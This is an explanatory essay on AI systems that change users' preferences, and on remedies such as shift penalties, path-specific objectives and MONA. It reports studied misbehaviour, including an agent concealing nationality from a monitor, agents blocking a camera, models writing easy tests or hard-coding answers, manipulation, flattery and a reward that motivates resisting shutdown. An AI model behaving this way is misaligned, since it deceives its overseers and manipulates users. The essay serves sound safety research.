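Vika's preferred solution, a reward that continues while the task stays done, gives an agent a reason to resist being shut down, as Lindner and colleagues note. They suggest using a causal diagram to identify the consequences of finishing the task. The agent must leave those alone but may undo its other effects. They can explain how to do this only for tasks with a definite end, and a news feed has none. They also suggest treating a large gap from the baseline as a signal to ask a person what is going on. That might well be enough in the reader's case, because she could answer that she had lost her job.

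### Tests outside the original simulation

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a system with a preference-shift penalty on real users, or to have applied one to a language model. The closest work penalizes something else or tests the penalty in a different way.

In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) balance clicks against harm in a model where recommendations change users' interests. In a film-recommendation simulation that starts from real data, their policies produced both more clicks and less harm than the alternatives. However, they penalize the consumption of harmful content rather than the change in interests.

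*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment with real users that tracked the share of celebrity videos in their feeds. It examines how a platform's estimate of a user's tastes responds to an intervention. Its authors expected this response to be strongest for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The experiment did not include a shift penalty, but it points to a complication in using one on a live platform, where the recommender will keep learning from whatever the penalty makes it show.

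The nearest test with language models is in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). One model played a seller trying to persuade a buyer, played by another model, to view a house. The penalty was *belief misalignment*, which measures how much further the buyer's beliefs about the house are from the truth after the conversation than before. An ordinary instruction-trained seller, Llama 3-8B-Instruct, scored 0.49. Training with PPO against the penalty reduced this to 0.11, but the seller's task score fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. A simpler method, supervised fine-tuning on filtered conversations, reduced belief misalignment to 0.25 with a task score of 0.52.

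As in the 2022 experiment, the measure of success was the one used in training, and language models both played the buyers and estimated what they believed. The measure also relied on the truth about a house, and there is no equivalent fact about what a person ought to want. Abdulhai and colleagues compared their measure, belief misalignment, with one that ignores the truth and counts only how far the buyer's beliefs moved. Across 60 conversations that 20 people rated for deceptiveness, the correlation with the ratings was 0.79 for belief misalignment and 0.74 for movement alone. Movement was therefore a fairly good sign of deception in those conversations, most of which featured a speaker with something to gain, but it would be a poorer sign in a classroom, where honest teaching also changes beliefs.

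## Removing the incentive instead of penalizing the change

A shift penalty measures how far people's preferences move, but not why the system moved them. In their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues instead let preferences change but set up training so that the system gets no reward from changing them. A news feed trained this way would still affect its readers' tastes, but it would have no incentive to choose headlines for that purpose.

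### What makes a state delicate

The method is meant for *delicate states*, which Farquhar and colleagues define as parts of the world that are both subtle and manipulable. A state is *subtle* if it is hard to specify a reward for it. For instance, there is no agreed ranking of political opinions to build into a feed, and designers who had one might doubt that they could specify it correctly. Sometimes the obstacle is legal, since a company that rewarded its trading program for moving a share price might be guilty of market manipulation. A state is *manipulable* if actions aimed at it can easily do harm.

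A system with no reason to aim at a delicate state could still damage it by accident. The method therefore also requires the state to be *stable*, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. The 2022 paper compares such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but not when someone fumbles with it at random or uses it as a mallet.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

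A designer can draw a *causal influence diagram* to find out which parts of the world a system could benefit from changing. The diagram has one node for the system's decision, one for its reward and one for each other relevant variable, with arrows from causes to effects. For a news feed, one arrow runs from the choice of headlines to clicks, because people click on what they see. A second path runs from the choice of headlines through the reader's later tastes to clicks.

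*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to define a control incentive exactly. For a news feed, the test is to replace the reader's tastes with those she would have had if the feed had shown some other set of headlines, while keeping everything else the same. The feed has a control incentive over her tastes if this replacement would change the expected reward under every best policy.

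They proved that a simple check shows where such incentives are possible. A system can have a control incentive over a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to its reward. Whenever such a chain exists, some choice of numbers will produce the incentive. The reader's later tastes lie on such a chain, but the tastes she had before she installed the app do not. Changing those earlier tastes would increase the feed's reward, because they affect her clicks, but nothing the feed does now can change them.

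The check requires designers to know what causes what, and it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. A feed that could gain one click a year by changing its readers' preferences has the same causal diagram as one that could double its traffic that way.

### The path-specific objective

Designers can't stop headlines from affecting tastes, but they can leave that effect out of the score that training uses. A *path-specific objective* does this by counting only the effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through the delicate state. For a given action a, the calculation has four steps:

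1. Choose a default action ā, such as showing a random headline, and a policy for the system's later actions.
2. Forecast how the delicate state would evolve after the default action.
3. Forecast how the rest of the world would respond to the real action.
4. Score the real action as if the delicate state had evolved as in step 2.

The system then picks the action with the highest value of

E[Σ R(Sₜ(a), Zₜ(ā))], summed over the later steps t.

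Here R is the reward, Sₜ(a) is the rest of the world at step t after the real action, and Zₜ(ā) is the delicate state as it would have been after the default action.

Suppose the news app shows one headline a day, and the reader currently opens budget stories 40% of the time and murder-trial stories 30% of the time (all numbers here are invented). Seeing a trial story today would raise her chance of opening one tomorrow to 60%. For an ordinary feed that plans two days ahead, two trial stories yield 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 expected clicks and two budget stories yield 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so it shows the trial stories. Now suppose the default is to show nothing, which leaves her tastes unchanged. The path-specific score uses those unchanged tastes, so two trial stories score 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and two budget stories still score 0.8. A feed that maximizes this score shows the budget stories.

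If a friend's podcast gives a user a taste for murder trials overnight, the feed will show her one the next day, because it bases each new decision on her actual tastes at the time.

A feed might also change her tastes indirectly, for example by recommending a discussion group whose members influence her. The method excludes effects through that route from the score as well.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make the forecast in step 2. The most principled is to simulate what a trusted default policy would have done to the delicate state. If that is too difficult, designers can write a rule for how the state usually drifts, or assume it stays at its present value. The forecast must not depend on the action the system is considering, because that would bring back the incentive.

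Experiments alone generally can't measure a path-specific effect beyond a single step. For example, today's headlines might lead the reader to spend more time in the app, and that time could affect both her tastes and the number of stories she sees. A randomized trial would measure the total effect on her clicks, but it couldn't separate the part that went through her tastes. Designers therefore need a simulator, or assumptions about how the causes work.

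### The ice cream and the river

The 2022 paper illustrates the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gets it there late, for a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
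|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Push | Reward 0, and the person falls in | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person and then takes the short way, for a total of 0 + 10 = 10. The path-specific agent scores the same plan as if the person were still on the path. In that case taking the short way achieves nothing, so the plan scores 0, and the agent goes the long way, which scores 1.

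A designer could get the same result here with a penalty of 11 for pushing, which would reduce the violent plan's total to −1. That works because the harm in pushing people into rivers is obvious, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write the penalty.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person by accident, and then took the short way, since the person was no longer blocking it. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting 11 for each push. The researchers consider this flexibility often desirable, because the agent adapts to changes without having a reason to cause them. The downside is that the path-specific objective would also give the agent no reason to pull the person out of the river, even if it could.

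### A test with a simulated recommender

For a more realistic test, Farquhar and colleagues adapted Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked on a recommendation then visited more often, and users became more interested in the types of article they were shown. Population-based training copied the best recommenders every 10 steps over 2,000 steps. This ordinarily favoured recommenders that had made their audience more predictable.

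The researchers treated users' tastes as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they reasoned that a service may fairly win visits by being good. They then changed the score that decided which recommenders to copy, so that it counted clicks as if users' tastes had followed the default forecast. They tried all three kinds of forecast: a random recommender as the default policy, a rule that slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite topic at each step, and tastes held at their starting values.

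Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts, though the random-recommender version slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy and the drift in loyalty were about the same as without the change. Training took less than 15% longer.

Some drift remained, however. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some, because the simulated users always grew fonder of what they saw. Removing the incentive reduced only the drift that came from selecting recommenders for their effect on tastes, not the drift that was a side effect of showing users articles.

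### When indifference is not enough

Tastes in this simulation are unstable, so a system with no incentive to change them can still change them a great deal. Better recommendations can even make the problem worse, because an accurate recommender repeatedly shows each user the same few topics, and this repetition makes tastes drift. A company could therefore remove every incentive to manipulate its users and still make their tastes change faster by improving its predictions.

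Farquhar and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which the stories that most interest someone with a certain outlook are also the ones that would radicalize him. A feed optimized only for his present interests will show him those stories and radicalize him, even though radicalizing him earns it no reward. Carroll and colleagues define incentives for influence broadly enough to include such side effects, partly because many real settings do not appear stable.

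Nobody knows how to prove that a state is stable, although a single bad case can prove that it isn't. The 2022 paper suggests that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures. That reasoning would need re-examining if one enforcer had authority over everyone. A company could get some evidence about a news feed by giving a random group of readers a version with no incentive to change them and checking whether their tastes still moved in a harmful direction. The result would apply only to that feed and those readers.

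### Frozen preference models and context swapping

A simpler way to make a system indifferent is to train a separate model of what a person likes, freeze it, and reward the system for the clicks that the model predicts. Everitt and colleagues proposed this for recommenders. Offering stories that suit the reader still raises the recommender's reward, but changing her tastes does not, because the frozen model's predictions stay the same even if her tastes change. In the terms of the 2022 paper, this is a path-specific objective that holds the delicate state fixed.

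The model has to predict what the original reader would click. If it also uses her recent history, a week of posts about murder trials will make it predict more clicks on the next one, and the feed can increase its predicted clicks by showing her such a week. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own. Even then, a frozen model goes out of date. If the reader takes up gardening in April, the feed will keep showing her posts that suit her January tastes until someone trains a new model.

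*Context swapping*, which Krueger and colleagues proposed, moves each recommender to a different group of users at every step, so another recommender serves the users it has just changed. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this weakens the incentive without removing it, because the rotation eventually brings each recommender back to the same users. In their simulation, context swapping slowed learning at first, and the recommenders caused less drift while they recommended poorly. Later it made them more accurate, and users' tastes drifted further.

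### Short horizons and the clickbait problem

A feed trained only on the next click can't learn to give up clicks in January to get more in June. Shortening the horizon therefore rules out any strategy that takes longer than the horizon to carry out or to produce its benefit. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, a system with a one-step horizon does not turn the original Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But if he is already one, the same system keeps him that way, because that is what he now rates highest.

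A short horizon can also create an incentive, as clickbait shows. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets more engagement than ordinary news at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trusting reader opens three stories per visit if the headlines are clickbait and two if they are honest. After one visit with clickbait, she opens only one story per visit, whatever the headlines. A feed trained to maximize clicks on the next visit chooses clickbait, because it gets three clicks instead of two. Over ten visits it gets 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 clicks, whereas honest headlines would have brought 20. A feed with a ten-visit horizon would have started with honest headlines. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

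The same example is a problem for indifference. If a feed scores every visit as if the reader still trusted it, ten visits with clickbait score 30 and ten with honest headlines score 20, so it shows her clickbait every time. Her disillusionment no longer lowers the score, which removes the feed's only incentive to avoid causing it. Carroll and colleagues found that clickbait is the best policy in their example whether a system scores by a person's initial preferences or by natural preferences.

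Designers can prevent this by counting the reader's taste in stories as delicate but not her trust, which they would treat like loyalty in the recommender simulation. The feed then still loses clicks if it loses her trust, but gains nothing by changing her taste. This works only if a model can tell trust and taste apart. A reader who stops opening political stories may have lost faith in the app or lost interest in politics, and her clicks look the same in both cases.

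### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

A tutoring program that learns only from a pupil's next answer has no incentive to teach fractions before algebra, since the benefit comes weeks later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to keep the short horizon without losing this kind of planning. At each step, training rewards the system for the immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Training never passes later rewards back to earlier actions. The tutor would teach fractions because a teacher approved of that step in advance, not because training had found that it raised later scores.

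MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score through a series of actions that its designers would not want. One example is a news feed that changes a reader's tastes over several months to get more clicks. Farquhar and colleagues used a causal influence diagram to prove that a system trained with MONA has a control incentive over its present reward and approval but not over any later state or reward. A news feed trained this way would therefore have no incentive to change what the reader will want next month.

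The researchers tested MONA in three settings, none of which measured anyone's preferences. In one, a language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its performance.

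In the second setting, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were correct but far too easy. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. In the third setting, a gridworld monitored by a camera, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. Ordinary training with a long enough horizon produced an agent that blocked the camera and pushed in a second box for extra reward. The agent trained with MONA did not do this.

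The method fails if approval depends on observed results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval for the loan summaries on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model then made, the hidden signals returned, because summaries that leaked the nationality led to more accurate decisions and so won more approval. If an editor approved headlines by checking how many clicks readers made a month later, the feed would again gain by changing those readers. To avoid this, she would have to judge each headline before seeing its results.

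Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge two further limitations. A system trained with MONA won't discover good strategies that its overseer can't recognize in advance. Their example is a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts thought was a blunder until the game was over. The system can also earn reward by deceiving the overseer about a single step. If the overseer is the user, as with a chatbot that learns from thumbs-up ratings, flattery earns as much reward as before.

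*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined how much MONA's results depend on the overseer. In data released with the original paper, from a version of the gridworld with neural-network agents, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases. MONA led to none, and its agents showed the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases, but its overseer had perfect foresight. Heath replaced that overseer with a pair of simple classifiers that learned from examples to predict intended behaviour and hacking. The best such run also had no hacking, but the agent showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely succeeds at anything has few chances to cheat. Most of the results also come from single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

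In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, because the risks were limited and monitoring could still catch most reward hacking. The case for waiting looks weaker now. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that AI agents often cheat, for instance by hard-coding solutions to the tests that check their work, and sometimes do so even when told not to. But MONA would not prevent all of this, because a system can hard-code an answer in one step.

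### Indifference compared with a penalty

The two approaches are mathematically similar. In the 2022 experiment by Carroll and colleagues, the penalty for leaving the natural baseline was xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜⁿᵃᵗ, the chosen item's value by current preferences minus its value by natural ones. Subtracting this full penalty from engagement, xₜ · uₜ, leaves only xₜ · uₜⁿᵃᵗ. The system then scores each item by the preferences the user would have had without the system, which is nearly a path-specific objective. However, xₜ is still the item she actually chooses, and her altered preferences affect that choice. A path-specific objective would also simulate the choice with her natural preferences.

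With a smaller weight, or with a distance that can't be negative, the methods differ most clearly in how they treat side effects. If a feed's ordinary recommendations happen to make readers more anxious, a penalty gives the feed a reason to change those recommendations if the preference model predicts the anxiety, while an indifferent feed has no such reason. For the unstable tastes in the recommender simulation, a penalty would at least have counted the drift that remained after the incentive was removed.

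Indifference does better when people change for reasons of their own. When the reader in the earlier example lost her job, a penalized feed with an outdated forecast could raise its score by reviving her old interest in the budget. A path-specific feed starts from her new tastes, so a retraining story scores 1 and a budget story scores 0. If the feed instead uses a model of her tastes frozen in January, the scores are reversed and it serves her badly. But it still can't raise its score by changing her back, because the score depends on what it shows her and not on what she comes to want.

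Resetting the baseline at each decision is a drawback when the system itself has caused harm. Once a feed has accidentally made a reader compulsive, a path-specific objective treats her compulsion as the new baseline, just as the agent takes the short route once the person is in the river. A penalty measured from the original baseline would give the feed an incentive to help her recover, but it would also bring back the problem of offsetting.

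To calculate a penalty, a company has to forecast how people's preferences would change under every policy that training tries, including manipulative ones for which it has little data. An indifferent system needs only a forecast for the default and a model of how people with given tastes would respond to what it shows them. A serious weakness of the penalty was that training could search for actions whose effects on preferences the forecast underestimated. Training an indifferent system can't do this, because the default forecast is the same for every action, but it can still exploit errors in the model of people's responses.

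The company loses much of that advantage if it has to show that tastes are stable, because it must then forecast how the indifferent system's actions affect people, which it had hoped to avoid. It could instead release the system to a small random group, measure how their preferences change, and add a penalty for any harmful drift that remains. It would then be forecasting the side effects of a system with no reason to manipulate anyone, and ordinary logs are more useful for predicting those than for predicting manipulation.

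## Deciding which changes to allow

A penalty on every shift would penalize an AI tutor that gives a pupil a love of poetry and a chatbot that helps a smoker lose her craving. A system with no incentive to change anyone would have no reason to do either. Designers who want such products to work have to decide which changes are acceptable and whose judgment of them counts. The person affected is the obvious judge, but the system may change their judgment too.

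### Eight objectives

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose users' preferences can change. Each relies on a different version of the person to judge what the system does. ("ParetoUD" combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability".)

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it permits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Any influence that raises later ratings enough | It rewards turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
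| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Any influence that the person ends up approving of | Earlier versions of the person have no say |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Anything that serves their original wishes | It can block later changes of mind, or make the person miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Anything that this hypothetical person would value | It gives no credit for improving on the natural course, and can still push people away from it |
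| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided that their preferences develop as they would have without the system | Only actions that leave this development unchanged | It rules out teaching and therapy, and often everything except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person as they are now, for the next step only | Influence that pays off at once | It allows clickbait and keeps a converted Bob converted |
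| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Whatever that version would value | Someone has to choose the version, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version that the person could become | Influence that no version rates below inaction | Inaction is often the only policy left |

Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under each objective in five small examples and labelled the results desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. They stress that the labels are their own moral judgments. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD were the only objectives that never led to a policy they considered undesirable. The best policy was inaction in all five examples under the first objective and in four under the second.

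Any objective calculated from the ratings alone must treat Bob the same as Diana, the tired woman with the AI trainer, because their ratings are identical. Designers who want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone need other information, such as how the change comes about. They could choose a separate objective for each case, but a social media feed influences people's hobbies, travel plans and party loyalties at once, usually with a single objective.

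### Serving a wish can change the person

Scoring a system by a person's initial preferences may not protect those preferences. The system can't change the preferences used to score it, but it may still have to change the person to achieve what they initially wanted.

Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. Carroll and colleagues have him rate life as a poet at −10 per step once he is living it. Suppose that each step is a year, that Derek rates a year as a poet at 10 while he still longs to be one, and that he always rates a year without poetry at 0. (The 10 and the 0 are invented.) Derek writes poetry only while his AI assistant encourages him. If it stops for a year, he gives up poetry and his old ambition returns.

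| What the assistant does over five years | Total as ambitious Derek judges it | Total as Derek rates each year at the time | Total as Derek judges it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourages him every year | 50 | −50 | −50 |
| Encourages him for four years, then stops | 40 | −40 | 40 |

An assistant that maximizes initial reward encourages Derek every year, so he spends five years doing something he once wanted to do but now hates. Natural-shifts reward leads to the same policy. Final reward is highest in the last row, where the assistant makes him unhappy for four years and then lets his ambition return, so that he ends up glad to have been a poet. The paper's best policy under final reward follows the same pattern.

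In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can satisfy his preference for two units only by replacing it, making him more anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. His original self rates this outcome at 0, up from −1, but the anxious Charlie rates it at −5 because he is now worried and still drinks less than he aims for.

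### Lock-in

Initial reward can also prevent change. *Lock-in* means entrenching present preferences or institutions in a way that blocks later legitimate change. Philosophers usually discuss it as a danger for whole societies, but Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to one person whom an AI system keeps in a particular state of mind. They note that the two meanings could overlap if a system were widespread and people used it for long enough.

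A version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook together, illustrates lock-in. A human player who starts out caring only about serving soup works with a robot partner. Doing a task makes the player enjoy it more, and putting a single onion in the pot would make them value handling onions as much as serving soup. They would then serve less soup, which would lower the score of a robot that judges the game by the player's initial preferences. The robot therefore has a reason to block the player from reaching an onion, even if the onion would help the team.

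A therapy chatbot could do something similar without physically blocking anyone. If a client endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the chatbot learns his preferences, the chatbot may encourage those patterns for months, even though he might otherwise have soon begun to question them.

A penalty measured from people's initial preferences would miss lock-in, where a system keeps them from changing their minds. A penalty measured from how their preferences would have shifted naturally would detect it, provided the forecast included the change that the system prevented. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

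### Requiring every possible self to agree

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow some influence without having to choose among a person's selves. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(inaction; θ) for every reachable θ.

Each θ is a state of mind the person could be in, and EU(π; θ) is the expected total reward of policy π as the person would judge it in that state. A state is reachable if at least one policy could lead to it. Pareto efficiency then rules out an acceptable policy if the person would judge another acceptable policy to be at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

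The rule permits some changes. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would agree with the undecided Taylor that staying undecided is worst. An AI adviser may therefore encourage either career. The rule doesn't require comparing one self's satisfaction with another's, so it avoids the assumption that made converting Bob look worthwhile.

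Any one of a person's possible selves can veto a policy. Bob's original self rates exposure to conspiracy theories far below being left alone, so the feed isn't allowed to show them to him. Tired Diana vetoes the nudge to exercise for the same reason. If a person had 20 possible selves and each independently had a 90% chance of approving a policy, all 20 would approve only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A person's selves tend to agree more often than independent ones would, but each additional self can only make approval less likely.

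The rule is stricter still because "reachable" selves include those that only a bad policy would create. A version of the pupil whom a hostile program had taught to despise poetry could therefore veto the poetry lessons. A more capable system can probably turn a person into a greater number of different selves, so the rule would permit it fewer actions. To exclude selves produced by manipulation, designers would have to decide what counts as manipulation, a decision the rule was meant to avoid.

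Requiring the selves to agree also doesn't restrict how the system influences a person. In the dehydration example, the system should frighten Charlie into aiming for three units under ParetoUD, because every version of him prefers the result to drinking one. Carroll and colleagues call this policy hard to assess.

### Asking beforehand

Designers who can't find a satisfactory objective could ask people for their approval instead. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* suggests that a recommender forecast how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for consent before showing it. Film classifications similarly warn viewers about a film's content in advance.

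When a person is asked to consent before a change, the change cannot have produced her answer. Consent also distinguishes cases that a shift penalty would treat the same. A smoker who asks a chatbot to help her lose her craving has approved a large shift, whereas the news reader never approved of her growing taste for murder trials.

For a news feed, the practical difficulty is deciding what to ask the reader. An app that shows 30 headlines a day and asked about each one would ask nearly 11,000 questions a year, each about a change too small to notice. The reader could agree to every crime story without agreeing to end up reading little else. The app could instead ask one question about the overall change, such as whether she minds reading three times as much crime news by the summer. That would require a reliable long-term forecast for one person, and existing methods are much better at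 predicting averages.

Consent can be mistaken, because even a well-informed person can't always foresee what a new life will be like. Derek would gladly consent to becoming a poet, but he may not know what that life would be like for him. Refusal can be mistaken too. Diana might be wrong to refuse the nudge, since she refuses it only because she is tired.

Relying on old consent can also lock people into preferences they no longer hold. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant follows her original instruction, it may protect her from a moment of weakness, or it may overrule a decision she made after recovering and thinking the matter through. The assistant cannot tell which from her earlier consent.

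### Asking afterwards

Testing a change in preferences by whether the person later endorses it is attractive because experience can inform the judgment. A pupil who has never enjoyed a poem is badly placed to judge whether he should learn to love poetry, but after a year of lessons he knows what he would have missed. The final-reward objective is attractive for the same reason, since it assumes that people's judgments generally improve with time and experience.

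However, influence can produce the endorsement that is supposed to justify it. In a variation on Alice's story, an assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied. The original Alice would have been horrified, but the test doesn't take her view into account.

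Bob can be converted in one step. He would rate the step at 10 if left alone, but at 100 after a single conspiracy theory changes his preferences. An objective based on his final judgment therefore favors converting him immediately.

Language models already face a version of this problem. When they are trained on human feedback, people usually compare finished answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues regard this as similar to final reward, because flattery or an authoritative tone in an answer can influence the person who then rates it.

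A company might try to avoid this by waiting until the influence has worn off before asking. That would expose many tricks, but Derek's case shows that it can fail. When his ambition returns, he approves of the years he hated while living them. Asking him at several points would give better evidence than asking once, though somebody would still have to decide what to do when his answers conflicted.

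### Preferences about preferences

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of attitude that ordinary measures of preference leave out. A *meta-preference* is a preference about what one's preferences are or should become, such as a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. A *preference-change preference* is about the method by which preferences change. The same smoker might accept counselling but not hidden messages in the films she watches.

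A designer can use these attitudes to identify which shifts a person would welcome. A researcher behind the consent proposal, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wants to enjoy them because he feels he is missing out on good food. Meta-preferences also tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy.

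Some philosophers and economists would prefer to consult idealized preferences, those a person would have with full information, time to think and no pressure from others. Franklin and colleagues reply that this ideal already contains meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional rather than calm, so a designer who corrects for emotion overrules them.

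A system that obeys meta-preferences can still try to change them. If the news reader wants to be a well-informed citizen, a feed could persuade her that following public affairs is pointless, then help her lose interest in the budget with her full approval. Nobody knows how easy this would be. A designer could also penalize changes to her meta-preferences, but she may have preferences about those changes too. A chronic illness or some other upheaval can also change her meta-preferences legitimately.

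Some meta-preferences also deserve little deference. A woman whose family taught her that ambition is unbecoming may wish she cared less about her career, and an assistant that respected this wish would help her give up something she values. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and self-advocacy. Franklin and colleagues would not let a weak meta-preference automatically override a strong ordinary preference, but they don't say how to compare the two.

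Existing formal models would need changes to use any of this. In the dynamic-reward model of Carroll and colleagues, a person in a given state of mind rates actions, so they express a view about influence only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people rate the transition from one state of mind to another, which would allow the smoker to directly score the loss of her craving.

### Checking the beliefs behind the change

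If Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist because a feed has misled him, the most obvious problem with the change is that it rests on falsehoods. A designer could therefore score every action by how the person would judge it if their beliefs were correct, an option that Carroll and colleagues mention. Deceiving people, whether with a conspiracy theory or the shop's false countdown, would then not raise the system's score, and the system could correct people's mistakes without penalty.

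It works less well for influence that involves no falsehood. Suppose a companion chatbot reminds a lonely man, accurately, that his friends rarely call and that it is always available. He may come to prefer its company to theirs without believing anything untrue. The opposite error is also possible. A girl might take up astronomy because she thinks there are cities on Mars, learn within a month that there are none, and study the planets happily for the rest of her life. Few people would want a tutoring program to undo her interest, even though it began with a mistake.

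People also disagree about what makes a belief correct. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed short free-text answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted all sides of a question, and others wanted facts that they thought political correctness had suppressed. The test is therefore easiest to apply to plain facts, such as when a polling station closes, and hardest to apply in politics, where people would most like protection from manipulation.

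### Judging the process

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, proposes judging a change in values by how it came about. In her example, a man who is bored by jazz suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening until he loves it, while a woman comes to love jazz in a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion. Since both end up with the same taste, Ammann locates the difference in the *legitimacy* of the change, which for her depends mainly on how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it.

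This explains why people can object to a change without disapproving of its result. It also gives designers something to check besides the user's opinions, such as whether an app tells users how it is changing their recommendations, whether it lets them reset their history, and how many of those who try to use it less succeed.

Preference changes caused by recommenders are harder to classify. In Ammann's third example, a viewer's feed fills with jazz videos and he becomes obsessed with jazz. Nobody forced him to watch, but he didn't set out to learn about jazz, and the company chose the videos largely for commercial reasons. She considers the change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and the hypothetical news reader's case is similar.

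Self-direction isn't always necessary for a legitimate change. Children can't usually opt out of school, and an addict may ask a clinic to hold him to his treatment even if he later begs to leave. Self-direction doesn't seem sufficient either. A gambler can freely install a betting app, remain able to delete it, and still gradually develop a compulsion through small bets. Ammann presents her account as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education.

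She also accepts that her criterion has a drawback. It would generally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, however good the result, because the people it changed would have had no part in the change.

Designers can combine these tests. The smoker's chatbot could pass all of them if she asked for its help, approves of the result, wanted to lose the craving, heard nothing false and could stop at any time. The false countdown fails several. A slow drift in someone's taste for news is harder to judge, because the reader never asked for it, may not mind it afterwards and could have closed the app at any time. Requiring a system to pass every test would rule out most such drift, but it would also rule out many accidental discoveries that people are glad they made.

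### Standards for a role

All of these tests start from what the affected person wants or believes, or from how much control they have. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong foundation. People construct preferences from reasons and values, which they cannot always reduce to a single scale. A theory of rational choice can specify how to pursue preferences consistently, but not which preferences are acceptable. When someone's preferences change, or conflict from one context to another, it is unclear what it would mean to serve those preferences.

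One proposal is that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. On this view, a tutoring program should do what a good tutor does. Good tutors change their pupils' tastes, but they also teach pupils to disagree, and they don't use flattery to keep them coming back. It then matters less whether the pupil should judge the lessons at eight or at eighteen, because the pupil doesn't set the standard at either age.

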